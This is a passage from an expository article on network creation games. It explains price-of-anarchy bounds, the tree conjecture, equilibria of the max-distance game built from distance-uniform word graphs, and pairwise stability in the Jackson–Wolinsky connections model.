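| 10¹⁸ | 2,000,000,001 | 15,000,015 | 656,253 |

The same approach gives a constant bound for lower prices, where α is below n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0. A variant of the argument shows that the number of players within reach is multiplied by n/α each time the distance roughly triples. Since n/α is more than n^ε, about 1/ε rounds are enough to reach half of the network. Demaine and colleagues obtain a bound of 4.667 × 3^⌈1/ε⌉ + 8, where ⌈1/ε⌉ is 1/ε rounded up. This is about 50 for α below √n (ε = 0.5) and about 276,000 for α below n^0.9 (ε = 0.1). The bound is constant for each ε, but it grows without limit as ε approaches 0 and the range of α extends toward n.

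Prices slightly above n and higher also have a constant bound, by a different argument about trees. Around α = n, the best upper bound was still 2^O(√log n) in September 2026, according to *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game is not constant* (Schlegel, 2026). Demaine and colleagues conjectured that the true answer is a constant there too, and nobody has found equilibria of the sum game whose ratio keeps growing with n. In the max game, however, growth arguments of this kind are not too pessimistic, because OpenAI's GPT Astra model found equilibria that reach 2^Θ(√log n), and Schlegel verified the proof.

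## When every equilibrium is a tree

The growth argument is least informative when α is close to n. A different argument works at higher prices, where players buy only the links needed to keep the network connected. Every equilibrium network is then a tree, and an equilibrium tree cannot cost much more than the optimum. Researchers have tried since 2003 to find out how high α must be to guarantee that every equilibrium is a tree.

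### The cost of a tree

Fabrikant and colleagues proved that an equilibrium network that is a tree costs less than five times the optimum. A short proof needs only one possible purchase, a link to a central player z. Every tree has a player z whose removal would leave branches of at most n/2 players each. One can find z by starting at any player and repeatedly stepping into any branch that holds more than half of the players. Suppose player u is d steps from z. A link to z would shorten u's distance to z and to everyone in the other branches by d − 1, and these players make up at least half of the total. Since u has not bought this link, (d − 1) × n/2 is at most α, so d is at most 1 + 2α/n.

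Any two players are therefore at most 2 + 4α/n steps apart. A tree has n − 1 links, so

social cost ≤ α(n−1) + n(n−1)(2 + 4α/n) = (n−1)(5α + 2n).

For α ≥ 2, the star is optimal and costs (n−1)(α + 2n − 2). The bound is less than five times this cost. For α < 2, every equilibrium costs less than 4/3 times the optimum, so the factor of five holds there too.

In a large network, the bound is about 7/3 times the optimum at α = n and 3 times at α = 2n. It approaches 5 only when α is many times n. When α is far above n², the true ratio is close to 1, because the n − 1 links cost far more than all the distances combined, which sum to less than n³/3 in any connected network.

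Equilibrium trees can still be noticeably worse than the star. Suppose one player buys links to ten others, and each of those buys links to ten more, for 111 players. At α = 100 this is an equilibrium. An outer player could buy a link to the central player and get one step closer to the 100 players outside their own group, but the 100 steps saved would only equal the link's price. The tree costs 55,000 and the star 35,200, a ratio of about 1.56. Similar trees with more levels and more links per player bring the ratio as close to 3 as one likes, so the upper bound for trees cannot be lowered below 3. *On the Tree Conjecture for the Network Creation Game* (Bilò and Lenzner, 2018) improved on the original upper bound of 5.

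### The original conjecture and its refutation

Fabrikant and colleagues conjectured that above some constant edge price, every equilibrium network is a tree. This would have bounded the price of anarchy by a constant for every α. Above that edge price, the bound of 5 for trees would apply, and below it, the bound of 6√α + 3 is at most a constant because α is.

Albers and colleagues refuted the conjecture with networks based on finite affine planes. An affine plane of order q is a geometry with q² points and q² + q lines. Each line contains q points, and any two points lie together on exactly one line. The lines form q + 1 families of q parallel lines, and each point lies on one line from every family. Such a plane exists for every prime q.

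The network has one player for each point and one for each line, or 2q² + q players in total. Each point has a link to every line through it, and parallel lines have links to each other. Any two players without a link are then two steps apart, with only one path of that length between them:

- Two points connect through the line they share.
- Two crossing lines connect through the point where they cross.
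- A point and a line that misses it connect through the parallel line that contains the point.

Each point buys the links to its lines, and either end buys the link between two parallel lines. Since everybody is already within two steps, an extra link reduces its buyer's total distance by only 1, and rearranging the same number of links doesn't reduce it at all. A player who buys j fewer links increases their total distance by at least qj, however they place the remaining ones, because there is no second short path. The network is therefore an equilibrium for every α from 1 to q, and it has many cycles. There are infinitely many primes, so no constant price is high enough to rule out cycles in networks of every size.

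For example, when q = 101 and α = 100, such an equilibrium can have 20,503 players, and its network costs only about 18% more than the star. The counterexample disproves the claim about trees, but it is not evidence of a high price of anarchy.

### Cycles at prices just below n

The affine planes give equilibria with cycles only up to a link price of about √(n/2), but such equilibria also exist at much higher prices. *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* (Dippel and Vetta, 2024) reports that Mamageishvili and colleagues disproved the conjecture for α ≤ n − 3.

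An example with 11 players shows where n − 3 comes from. Two hubs each buy links to three outer players. Three more players, the connectors, each buy a link to both hubs. Any two connectors form a cycle of four with the hubs. At α = 8 this network is an equilibrium, because none of the obvious changes produces a gain:

- A connector who drops the link to one hub saves 8, but that hub and its three outer players are then two steps farther away, which adds 8.
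- A connector could replace both links with a single link to another connector. This saves 8 and brings that connector one step closer, but the two hubs, the six outer players and the third connector are each one step farther away. The net increase in distance is again 8.
- An outer player who buys a link to the other hub pays 8 and gets two steps closer to four players.
- A hub that buys a link to the other hub pays 8 and saves 4.

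The remaining options are no better. The first and third changes fix the price at twice the size of a hub's group (the hub and its outer players), which is n minus the number of connectors. With two connectors, the price would be n − 2, and a connector would gain 1 from the second change. The design therefore needs at least three connectors, and exactly three gives α = n − 3. With more connectors, the same design produces a cyclic equilibrium at every even price from 4 to n − 3.

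Researchers therefore revised the tree conjecture. The revised conjecture is that every equilibrium is a tree when α > n, though some papers include α = n.

### From 273n down to 2n

In a 2003 class project, Lin proved that all equilibria are trees once α is above roughly n^(3/2), and Albers and colleagues lowered the threshold to 12n log n. Mihalák and Schlegel were the first to reach a constant multiple of n, at 273n, though this improves on the earlier bound only for networks of at least several million players. Mamageishvili and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 65n, and Àlvarez and Messegué to 17n.

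In 2018 Bilò and Lenzner lowered the threshold to 4n − 13. Dippel and Vetta lowered it to 3n − 3 in *An Improved Bound for the Tree Conjecture in Network Creation Games* (2021), and in a 2024 paper they proved the conjecture for α > 2n. For 1,000 players, the proven threshold is 2,000 and the conjectured one is 1,000.

All the proofs from 273n onward assume that an equilibrium contains a cycle and look for a player who would gain by changing links. They work within a block, a part of the network that would stay connected if any one of its players left, and that cannot grow without losing this property. Every cycle lies inside a block of at least three players, so ruling out such blocks proves that the equilibrium is a tree.

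Most of the proofs before 2018 did this by estimating the average number of links per player within the block. Players who buy links beyond those of a shortest-path tree must be far apart, which keeps the average close to 2. But players with only two links in the block cannot cluster together, which pushes the average up. The two estimates contradict each other once α is a large enough multiple of n.

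### Why a short cycle must run one way

Dippel and Vetta use a step from Bilò and Lenzner that shows how such an argument works. On the shortest cycle in an equilibrium network, the shorter way around between any two players is also a shortest path in the whole network, because a shortcut would create a shorter cycle. The claim is that for α > 2(n−1), each player on this cycle buys exactly one of the cycle's links, so the purchases all run in the same direction.

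The cycle has as many links as players, so if this were false, some player v would buy both of their links on the cycle. Take the link on the cycle that is farthest from v, and let u be its buyer. Let D(u) and D(v) be the sums of the distances from u and v to all other players. Both players have an alternative to the links they currently buy.

1. u could replace the far link with a link to v. No shortest path from v needs the far link, because both of its ends can reach v the other way around. So u could reach anyone by going to v first, which takes at most one step more than v needs. The number of links u pays for stays the same. Since u does not gain by this, D(u) ≤ D(v) + n − 1.
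2. v could drop both links on the cycle and buy one link to u. The players at the other ends of the dropped links can reach u without passing through v, so v could reach anyone by going to u first, again with at most one extra step. This saves v the price of one link. Since v does not gain either, D(v) ≤ D(u) + n − 1 − α.

With 1,000 players and α = 2,000, D(u) − D(v) is at most 999 by the first inequality and at least 1,001 by the second. The inequalities cannot both hold, so one of the two players would change links. In general, adding the inequalities gives α ≤ 2(n−1).

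The one-way direction also forces cycles to be long. Suppose the shortest cycle has k players. To reach any given player, at most half of the players on the cycle need the link they bought there. Averaging over all destinations shows that some player on the cycle needs their own link for at most n/2 of them. Dropping it would add at most k − 2 steps to each of those paths, since the rest of the cycle is a detour. In equilibrium α is therefore at most (k − 2) × n/2, so k is at least 2α/n + 2. For α above 2n, every cycle has at least seven players.

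### Too many links for one block

The rest of the 2024 proof compares every player in the block with r, the one whose total distance to all players is smallest. Given a tree of shortest paths from r to all players, an out-link is a link of the block that is not in the tree.

Suppose u buys two out-links. If u replaced both with one link to r, the tree would still be intact, so u could reach any node in at most one step more than r needs. The sum of r's distances is no larger than u's, so u's total distance would rise by at most n − 1, while u would save α. When α > n − 1, u gains by switching, so nobody buys two out-links.

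The case is harder when u buys one out-link and also a link down the tree to a player v, who buys an out-link too. If u replaces both links with one to r, the branch below v loses its path up the tree. Its players can still reach r through v's out-link, by a path at most two steps longer than the old one. (This path avoids u because the network has no short cycles.) The branch contains at most n/2 players, because otherwise v's distances would have a smaller sum than r's. The detour therefore adds at most 2 × n/2 = n to u's cost, on top of the earlier n − 1, so u gains when α > 2n.

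Suppose the block has h players and m out-links. The tree contributes another h − 1 links within the block, so the block has h − 1 + m links in total, with 2h + 2m − 2 ends. Every player in the block has at least two links there, which accounts for 2h of the ends and leaves 2m − 2.

Dippel and Vetta show that there are too few of these spare ends. Each out-link defines a group of three players: its buyer and the next two players on the tree path towards r. If a player has only two links in the block, whoever bought the link to that player could link directly to the next one instead. The buyer would gain from this swap unless many others were attached to the skipped player outside the block. If two of the three players had only two links in the block, so many others would be attached nearby that one of the three would gain by replacing a link with one to r. At least two of the three must therefore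 have a third link in the block. That requires two spare ends for each out-link, or 2m altogether, but only 2m − 2 exist. Some of these groups can overlap, but r's own spare links more than make up for the overlap.

Both the one-way cycles and the harder case above rely on a price of about 2n. Below that price, the shortest cycle may contain a player who buys both of their links in the cycle, and the proof then has no starting point. Dippel and Vetta call this a natural limit. They suggest studying next when a cycle that does not run one way could exist.

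### Small blocks between n and 2n

The price of anarchy can be bounded without ruling out every cycle. In *On the Price of Anarchy for High-Price Links*, Àlvarez and Messegué (2019) proved that for any fixed ε > 0 and α > n(1 + ε), every block in an equilibrium network has at most a constant number of players, where the constant may depend on ε but not on n. At α = 1.5n, an equilibrium network of a billion players might therefore contain a cycle, but only within a block no larger than that constant.

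They also proved that for α > n, the diameter of an equilibrium network with cycles exceeds the diameter of its block by at most 250. A block with few players has a small diameter, so the whole network's diameter is bounded. The price of anarchy is at most the diameter plus one, so it is constant for every α above n(1 + ε). This guarantee is much looser than the factor of 5 for trees, since the 250 alone would allow a ratio above 250.

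Their proof combines the two older methods. The growth argument of Demaine and colleagues, applied inside a block of h players, limits the block's diameter to 2^O(√log h). This tightens the upper estimate of the average number of links per player enough to contradict the lower estimate unless the block is small. Àlvarez and Messegué conjecture that block size is bounded for every α > n. This is weaker than the tree conjecture, which rules out blocks of three or more players.

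### What is known at each price

The table covers the local connection model for large n. In each row, ε is any fixed positive number, however small.

| Edge price α | Are all equilibria trees? | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No, only the complete network is an equilibrium | 1 |
| From 1 to below 2 | No | Below 4/3 |
| Fixed, above 2 | No | At most 4, and tends to 1 unless α is a whole number |
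| Growing, up to n^(1−ε) | No | At most a constant that depends on ε |
| From n^(1−ε) to n − 3 | No | At most 2^O(√log n) |
| From n − 3 to n(1 + ε) | Unknown | At most 2^O(√log n) |
| From n(1 + ε) to 2n | Unknown, but blocks have bounded size | At most a constant that depends on ε |
| Above 2n | Yes | Below 5 |

The constant price of anarchy conjecture, that a single constant bounds the ratio at every edge price α, remains open only for prices near n. Proving the revised tree conjecture would show that the ratio is below 5 for every α above n, but it would not settle prices such as n/2 or n/log n, where cyclic equilibria exist. Conversely, the ratio could be bounded by a constant at every price even if some equilibria above n contained cycles.

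In September 2026 Schlegel, whose work showed that the ratio is not constant in the max game, called the sum game at α = Cn, for a constant C, the most important open case. By the result of Àlvarez and Messegué, the ratio there can grow with n only if C ≤ 1. Schlegel notes that the max-game construction does not produce equilibria of the sum game. OpenAI's models solved many problems that autumn, but apparently not this one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 77 groups of results in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and none is about network creation games.

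## Players who care only about the farthest player

The max game changes a single term of the local connection model. Player u still pays α for each link, but only one distance counts:

cost(u) = α × (number of links u buys) + (distance from u to the farthest player).

Demaine and colleagues introduced this version for players who want a worst-case guarantee. Wang (2021), in *On Tree Equilibria in Max-Distance Network Creation Games*, adds that it suits messages that travel in parallel. Someone who posts a photo on Facebook and relies on friends to share it further waits only until the last person sees it, because everyone else sees it sooner.

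### What a link is worth

A link that brings its buyer closer to many players at once benefits the buyer in the sum game, but in the max game it is worth nothing if even one of the most distant players remains as far away as before. In a star of 100 players, for example, an outer player is two steps from 98 others and has to buy links to all of them to reduce the farthest distance from 2 to 1.

The star's social cost is α(n−1) + 2n − 1. The complete network reduces the players' distances to their farthest players by n − 1 steps in total but needs (n−1)(n−2)/2 more links, so it is optimal only when α is at most 2/(n−2), or about 0.02 for 100 players.

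Link prices also have a different scale in the max game. A price of 20 is very low for a large network in the sum game, but in the max game a link at that price is worth buying only if it cuts the buyer's distance to the farthest player by more than 20 steps, whatever the size of the network.

### Bounds at low and high prices

When α is below 1/(n−2), any player with missing links can buy them all for less than 1 and cut their distance to the farthest player by at least 1. The complete network is therefore the only equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 1. When α is between 1/(n−2) and 2/(n−2), the price of anarchy is at most 2.

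As in the sum game, every equilibrium is a tree when the link price α is high enough, but here the threshold does not depend on the number of players n. Dropping a link on a cycle of c players saves α and adds at most c − 2 to the distance to the farthest player, so every cycle in an equilibrium network has at least α + 2 players. Demaine and colleagues concluded that when α ≥ n, every equilibrium is a tree and the price of anarchy is at most 2. Mihalák and Schlegel lowered the threshold for trees from n to 129, and Wang lowered it to 19.

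Wang's proof adapts the two estimates of the average number of links per player in a block that earlier proofs used for the sum game:

- Players with only two links in the block cannot form long chains. If four came in a row, one of the players along the chain would replace their link to the next player with a link three places ahead. The players skipped, and everyone attached to them outside the block, are too close to matter, and everybody farther away gets closer. The average is therefore at least 2.2.
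- If two players who buy links outside a shortest-path tree were close together, somebody between them would replace two links with a single link to the tree's central player. The average is therefore below 2 + 2/⌈(α−1)/2⌉.

Once α exceeds 19, the second estimate is below 2.2, so no equilibrium network contains a cycle. The lowest price that guarantees trees is probably well under 19, and Wang notes that most steps of the proof work for any α above 5. But it cannot be lower than 3. If seven players form a cycle and each buys a link to the next, the network is an equilibrium for every α from 1 to 3. A player who drops their link increases their distance to the farthest player from 3 to 6, and replacing it with a different link cannot bring that distance below 3.

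An equilibrium tree costs less than three times the optimum. A player at one end of the longest path could buy a link to the centre of the tree, which would roughly halve their distance to the farthest player. In equilibrium, this reduction is no greater than the link's price, α, so the diameter is at most 2α + 3.

At high prices, trees can come close to this factor of three. Suppose α = 20 and three long paths lead from a centre to three hubs. Each hub has bought links to many outer players, who are 21 steps from the centre. The players next to the centre bought the links to it, and the other players on the paths bought the links leading outwards. An outer player who bought a link to the centre would reduce their farthest distance from 42 to 22, which equals the link's price of 20, so the player would gain nothing. With enough outer players, the tree costs about 2.8 times as much as the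 star.

### The prices in between

The growth argument also works in the max game, except that a player who wants to bring the farthest player k steps closer may need links into every distant part of the network. In equilibrium those links must cost at least k, so there are at least k/α such parts. Each part contains at least as many players as the smallest number within k steps of any player. Wang lists the resulting bound of 2^O(√log n) for every α.

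For very low prices, the argument gives a constant bound, as it does in the sum game. Earlier work gave one for prices up to about 1/√n, and Schlegel's 2026 paper extends the range to n^(−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

| Edge price α in the max game | Upper bound on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Below 1/(n−2) | 1 |
| From 1/(n−2) to below 2/(n−2) | 2 |
| From 2/(n−2) to n^(−ε) | A constant that depends on ε |
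| From n^(−ε) to 19 | 2^O(√log n) |
| Above 19 | 3 |
| n or more | 2 |

In 2012 Demaine and colleagues still thought a single constant might cover all of these rows. Schlegel's paper of September 2026 rules this out by giving equilibria at α = 1 whose cost, relative to the star, grows as 2^(√(log₂ n) − O(log log n)). This matches the upper bound up to a constant factor in the exponent. GPT Astra found the results and the proofs, which Schlegel then verified. OpenAI had announced the model's launch on September 3, in *GPT-6 Astra*.

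### Networks in which almost everyone is equally far away

An equilibrium of the max game can have a high total cost only if it has long distances that no player gains by buying links to shorten. Alon, Demaine and colleagues (2010) found a weaker version of this in *Basic Network Creation Games*. In their game, links have no price, and a player can only delete a link or replace it with another. When players care about the farthest distance, equilibria with n players can have a diameter of about √n.

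The example is a grid that wraps around at the edges, with diagonal links. Whatever link a player adds, some other player is as far as possible from them in one direction of the grid and almost as far from their new neighbour in the other. A version with d directions withstands d − 1 new links at once, but its diameter is only about n^(1/d). This is not enough for the max game, where a player may buy any number of links, because a network with long distances has to withstand nearly as many new links as there are steps between distant players.

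The same paper introduced the networks that eventually made this possible. A network is ε-distance-uniform if, for some distance d, every player is exactly d steps from all but a fraction ε of the players. Random networks with enough links are an example, because the number of players within reach multiplies by about the same factor at every step, so the last step reaches most of the network. In these random networks d is at most proportional to log n, and Alon and colleagues conjectured that the diameter of every distance-uniform network is similarly small.

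Lavrov, Loh and Messegué (2017), in *Distance-Uniform Graphs with Large Diameter*, disproved the conjecture with a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi. Its positions are words of k letters in which no two neighbouring letters are the same. There are two kinds of move:

- An adjustment changes the last letter to any other letter that differs from the one before it, so ABCD can become ABCE.
- A swap exchanges the last two letters, so ABCD becomes ABDC. If the word ends in a longer stretch in which these two letters alternate, the swap exchanges them throughout the stretch, so ABAB becomes BABA.

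Two words have a link between them if one move leads from one to the other. Getting from AB to CD takes three moves: AB → AC → CA → CD. The first letter can change only through a swap, so C has to enter at the end of the word first, and D can enter only after C has moved to the front. From ABC to DEF it takes seven moves:

ABC → ABD → ADB → ADA → DAD → DAE → DEA → DEF.

Two words of k letters with no letter in common are exactly 2^k − 1 moves apart. To see why no route is shorter, consider a shortest route between the closest such pair. The two kinds of move alternate along it, because two adjustments in a row could be merged into one and two swaps in a row would cancel out. It starts and ends with an adjustment, because a swap at either end would mean an even closer pair existed.

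Deleting the last letter of every word on the route removes the adjustments and turns the swaps into moves in the puzzle with k − 1 letters. If that puzzle needs at least 2^(k−1) − 1 moves, the route has at least that many swaps and, with one more adjustment than swaps, at least 2^k − 1 moves in total.

With a large alphabet, almost all pairs of words have no letter in common, so almost all pairs are this far apart. With 39 letters and k = 2, there are 39 × 38 = 1,482 words, and each is three moves from 90% of the others. Each additional letter in the words roughly doubles the distance. Lavrov and colleagues also proved that distances in a distance-uniform network cannot grow faster than this, apart from a constant factor in the exponent.

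### From words to an equilibrium

The network of words is not itself an equilibrium of the max game. With 39 letters and k = 2, each word has links to 38 others, so each player would have to build 19 links on average to stay within three steps of everybody. Schlegel's construction changes the network in two ways.

The first change is to make two copies of every word, a left and a right one, and to link each left copy only to the right copies of the words one move away. The resulting graph is called the bipartite double cover. Each move now switches sides. Getting from the left copy of AB to the right copy of CD still takes three moves, but getting to the left copy of CD takes an even number of moves and therefore at least four, as in AB → AE → AC → CA → CD.

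The second change puts a new player, here called a connector, in the middle of every link, so every move now takes two steps. The connector buys a link to the word player at each end, and word players buy nothing.

For k = 2 this gives 2,964 word players and 56,316 connectors, 59,280 players in total. Every player is exactly eight steps from its farthest player. A word player's farthest players are other word players on the same side, four moves away. A connector's farthest players are other connectors, one step from words that are three moves from its own. At α = 1 a word player's cost is therefore 8 and a connector's is 2 + 8 = 10. The social cost is 586,872, about 3.3 times the star's 177,838.

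### Why nobody changes their links

A single argument covers every way a player could change purchases. Buying nine or more links cannot help, because nine links and a distance of 1 already give a cost of 10. Suppose, then, that the player buys at most eight. A connector stands between two words of two letters each, so the player and the eight new neighbours involve at most 9 × 4 = 36 letters. That leaves at least three of the 39 letters uninvolved, say X, Y and Z.

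Some connector stands between the left copy of XY and the right copy of XZ, and none of the player's new neighbours shares a letter with either word. This connector is therefore seven steps from each new neighbour that is a word player and eight steps from each that is a connector, so the player remains far from it wherever the new links lead.

A word player is seven steps from the connector through the old links and at least eight through a new one, so the player's farthest distance cannot fall below 7. Buying one or more links would bring the player's total cost to at least 1 + 7 = 8, which is no lower than before.

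A connector has no links except those it buys, so it has three kinds of alternative:

- With two or more links, it still needs one step to a neighbour and at least seven more to the distant connector, for a cost of at least 2 + 8 = 10.
- With a single link, it saves 1, but its only neighbour is eight steps from somebody. For a word player, that somebody is the copy of XY on the same side, and for another connector it is the distant connector. The farthest distance is then at least 9 and the cost at least 10.
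- With no links, its cost is infinite.

The construction needs two copies of every word so that a connector can't gain by switching to a single link. With only one copy, every word player would be within seven steps of everybody. A connector could then replace both of its links with one link to a suitable word player, keep its farthest distance of 8, and save 1.

The same argument works for longer words. The farthest distance is 2^(k+1), and the alphabet must be large enough that some letters remain after a player has bought that many links. An alphabet of 2k(2^(k+1) + 1) + 3 letters is enough.

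| Letters per word (k) | Alphabet | Players | Farthest distance | Cost relative to the star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 59,280 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 105 | about 120 million | 16 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 267 | about 1.3 trillion | 32 | 11.3 |

The ratio has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. Going from k = 2 to k = 3 requires about 2,000 times as many players and does not quite double the ratio. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 requires about 11,000 times as many players again. Smaller networks could reach the same ratios, because the two words next to a connector always share letters and so the alphabets could be somewhat smaller. Even so, the result matters mainly because it shows that no constant bound exists. It gives little reason to expect large losses in networks of ordinary size.

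### A tie at exactly one price

The network with 59,280 players is an equilibrium only at α = 1, because several of the comparisons above are ties. The left copy of AB could buy a link to the right copy of CD, which would reduce its farthest distance from 8 to 7. This saving equals the price at α = 1, but at any lower price the word player would buy the link. At any higher price, a connector would replace its two links with one link to a suitable word player, because its farthest distance would rise only from 8 to 9.

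The expensive equilibria of the sum game at whole-number prices have the same weakness, although their ratio stays below 3/2. The construction does not show whether the ratio also grows with n at other prices between n^(−ε) and 19, such as 0.5 or 2.

It also depends on players ignoring everyone but the farthest player. One distant connector is enough to make a new link unattractive in the max game, but in the sum game its distance would be only one of 59,279. The link from the left copy of AB to the right copy of CD would bring its buyer closer to 1,370 word players on the left side alone, at a price of 1. A higher price would deter that purchase, but it would also give connectors more reason to drop one of their links.

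## Payoffs that fade with distance

In the max game only the most distant player matters. Economists usually assume nearly the opposite, that a direct contact is worth most and that each intermediary reduces the value. In a game with geodesic utility, player i receives a benefit b(d) from every other player at distance d and pays c for each of i's own links:

payoff of i = (sum of b(d) over all other players) − c × (number of i's links).

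The benefit b(d) never rises with distance, and b(∞) = 0, so a player whom i cannot reach adds nothing to i's payoff. The choice of b reflects what the network is for. Shahrivar and Sundaram (2016), in *The Game-Theoretic Formation of Interconnections Between Networks*, give the example of a power substation that can use sensor data only if it arrives within k steps. The substation's benefit is constant up to distance k and zero beyond.

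### The connections model

The best-known case is the connections model of Jackson and Wolinsky, where a player at distance d is worth b(d) = δ^d for some δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, a friend is worth 0.5, a friend of a friend 0.25, and a player three links away 0.125. When δ is close to 1, players care almost only about whom they can reach, as in the models without decay that Bala and Goyal studied.

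Two agents must both consent to form a link, and each pays c, so the link costs 2c in total. Pairwise stability is therefore the natural test.

The best network follows from counting pairs, as in the local connection model. A linked pair adds 2δ − 2c to welfare, and an unlinked pair adds at most 2δ², which it reaches only at distance 2. With |E| links,

welfare ≤ n(n−1)δ² + 2|E|(δ − δ² − c).

When c is below δ − δ², each link raises the bound, and the complete network is the only optimum. When c is above δ − δ², links beyond those needed to connect people are a waste, so any group of connected players should form a star. A star with m players has a welfare of

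(m−1) × (2(δ − c) + (m−2)δ²).

The value per link grows with m, so one large star is better than several small ones if it is worth building. A star of all n players has positive welfare when c is below δ + (n−2)δ²/2. Above that threshold, the empty network is best.

This upper limit can be far higher than the value of a direct contact. With 100 players and δ = 0.5, the limit is 12.75, while a direct contact is worth only 0.5. A planner would build the star even if each link cost 12 to each of the two players it joins, because the link also gives an outer player indirect access to the 98 other outer players.

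### Which networks survive

If c is below δ − δ², any two unlinked players would both gain from a link, so only the complete network is stable. If c is between δ − δ² and δ, the star is stable. The hub gets δ from each outer player, which is more than c, and two outer players would each gain only δ − δ² from a link between them, which is less than c. Other networks may be stable too. With four players, the line is stable when c is between δ − δ³ and δ, and the cycle is stable when c is between δ − δ² and δ − δ³.

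When the link cost c exceeds δ, players cut any link to someone who has no other links, because it brings them only δ. Every player in a stable network therefore has either no links or at least two. The outer players in a star have one link each, so a star cannot be stable. The only other network that can be optimal at these costs is the empty one, so every non-empty stable network is inefficient.

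A stable network cannot contain two separate groups of linked players, whatever the link cost. If player i finds a link to j worth keeping, then a player k from another group would gain even more from linking to j, since k would also reach i. By the same reasoning, j would gain from linking to k, so j and k would form the link.

For five players and δ = 0.5, one can list the outcomes above c = 0.25 fairly completely:

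| Price c for each end | Best network | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete | Complete |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Star | Star, five-player cycle and possibly others |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | Star | Five-player cycle, empty |
| 0.5625 to 0.875 | Star | Empty |
| Above 0.875 | Empty | Empty |

### A hub that loses by its position

At c = 0.6, the five-player star has a welfare of 2.2. Each outer player gets 0.5 from the hub and 0.25 from each of the three others, and pays 0.6, for a payoff of 0.65. The hub gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 and pays 2.4, for a payoff of −0.4. Cutting a link raises the hub's payoff by 0.1, so it cuts them all. The resulting empty network has a welfare of 0 and is stable, because a first link would give each of the two players it connects 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

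The hub's loss isn't the whole explanation, because networks that benefit everybody also fall apart. In a cycle, each of the five players has a payoff of 0.3. But a player who cuts one link becomes the end of a line and gets 0.3375. From there, each further cut benefits the player who makes it:

| Network | Payoffs | Welfare | Who gains by cutting a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of five | 0.3 each | 1.5 | Anyone, by 0.0375 |
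| Line of five | 0.3375, 0.175, 0.3, 0.175, 0.3375 | 1.325 | A player next to an end, by 0.1 |
| Line of four | 0.275, 0.05, 0.05, 0.275 | 0.65 | A player next to an end, by 0.1 |
| Line of three | 0.15, −0.2, 0.15 | 0.1 | The middle player, by 0.1 |
| One pair | −0.1 each | −0.2 | Either player, by 0.1 |
| Empty | 0 each | 0 | Nobody |

*The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* (Jackson, 2001) gives an example with four players. When c is between δ and δ + δ²/2, the empty network is the only stable one, yet all four players would be better off connected in a line.

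The collapse depends on players not looking ahead. The first player to cut a link in the cycle gains 0.0375 at first but ends up with nothing. Jackson considers this short-sightedness plausible in large networks, where a firm connecting to the internet can hardly predict how the internet will change in response. It is less plausible for airlines choosing alliance partners.

### Who pays for the hub

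The star fails at c = 0.6 because its hub must pay half of every link. Suppose instead that one player can buy a link alone for the full 1.2, as in the local connection model. If the outer players buy the links, each gets 1.25 − 1.2 = 0.05 and the hub gets 2. An outer player who dropped the link would get 0, and one who linked to another outer player instead would get 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. So the star is a Nash equilibrium, with the same welfare of 2.2.

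One-sided purchase doesn't remove the problem entirely. The empty network is still an equilibrium, since a player who bought links to k others would gain 0.5k and pay 1.2k. The outer players also stop buying once c exceeds 0.625, when a link costs more than 1.25. A planner would build the star up to c = 0.875, because the planner counts the 0.5 that each link gives the hub and an outer player ignores it.

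Players might also keep the two-sided rule and compensate the hub. Jackson and Wolinsky examined this for three players, assuming that the two ends of every link benefit equally from its existence. In the line A–B–C, A and C then each pay B a third of δ². At δ = 0.5 and c = 0.3, this reduces their payoffs from 0.45 to about 0.367 each. If A and C link to each other, B is no longer an intermediary, the payments stop, and each player gets 0.4. A and C therefore add the link, which they would not have done without the payments, and welfare falls from 1.3 to 1.2.

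Compensation thus gives the player in the middle bargaining power, and others pay for links to reduce that power. Jackson and Wolinsky apply the same idea to a firm that bargains with its workers over wages. For some link costs, the line produces more in total, but the firm earns more if all three workers communicate directly, because no worker is then indispensable.

### Stable networks with too many links

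Not all losses in the connections model come from missing links. Immorlica's *Algorithmic and Economic Aspects of Networks* lists the empty network as the only stable one whenever c exceeds b(1), but the five-player cycle is a counterexample. At c = 0.55, a player who cut a link would lose 0.5625 in benefits and save only 0.55, so every player keeps both links. The cycle has a welfare of 2, compared with 2.6 for the star.

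Jackson and Wolinsky give a larger example with 16 players, δ = 0.9 and c = 1. Four players are the corners of a tetrahedron, and two more lie along each of its six edges. Every link is worth keeping because it brings the two players it joins closer to enough others, and no new link would benefit both players. The network has three more links than the star (18 instead of 15) and longer distances, so its welfare is about 140, compared with about 167 for the star.

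A stable network can also have too many links when c is below δ. Take ten players in two groups of five, with links between all players in different groups and none within a group. At δ = 0.5 and c = 0.35, a player who cuts a link saves 0.35 but loses 0.375 in benefit, because the player at the other end is then three steps away. Adding a link within a group would give each of the two players only 0.25, which is less than c. The network is therefore stable, with 25 links and a welfare of 17.5, while the star has nine links and a welfare of 20.7.

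For c between δ − δ² and δ − δ³, the number of links determines how inefficient a stable network is. Two players at distance 3 or more would both gain by linking, so every pair in a stable network is within distance 2. Welfare then equals the bound n(n−1)δ² + 2|E|(δ − δ² − c), which falls with every extra link. Baumann and Stiller (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy of a Network Creation Game with Exponential Payoff*, reduced the price of anarchy to finding the largest number of links in a stable network. Their model also requires both players to consent to a link. They found stability conditions that can be checked locally, without computing payoffs across the whole network, and used them to describe all the stable networks. They also showed that the process of adding and cutting links can cycle.

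### Worthless instead of infinitely bad

The local connection model fits the same formula if b(d) = −d, except that an unreachable player contributes −∞ instead of 0. In both models, the first threshold is c = b(1) − b(2), above which a planner switches from the complete network to the star. This threshold is δ − δ² in the connections model and 1 with linear distance costs (α = 2 when one player pays for both ends).

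At higher link prices, the two models differ because they treat disconnected players differently. In the local connection model, a hub that has bought its links keeps them at any price. In the connections model, a hub loses only δ by dropping a link. The empty network can therefore be both stable and optimal in the connections model. A stable network can also have a welfare of 0 when the best network has 2.2, so there is no finite ratio between the two.

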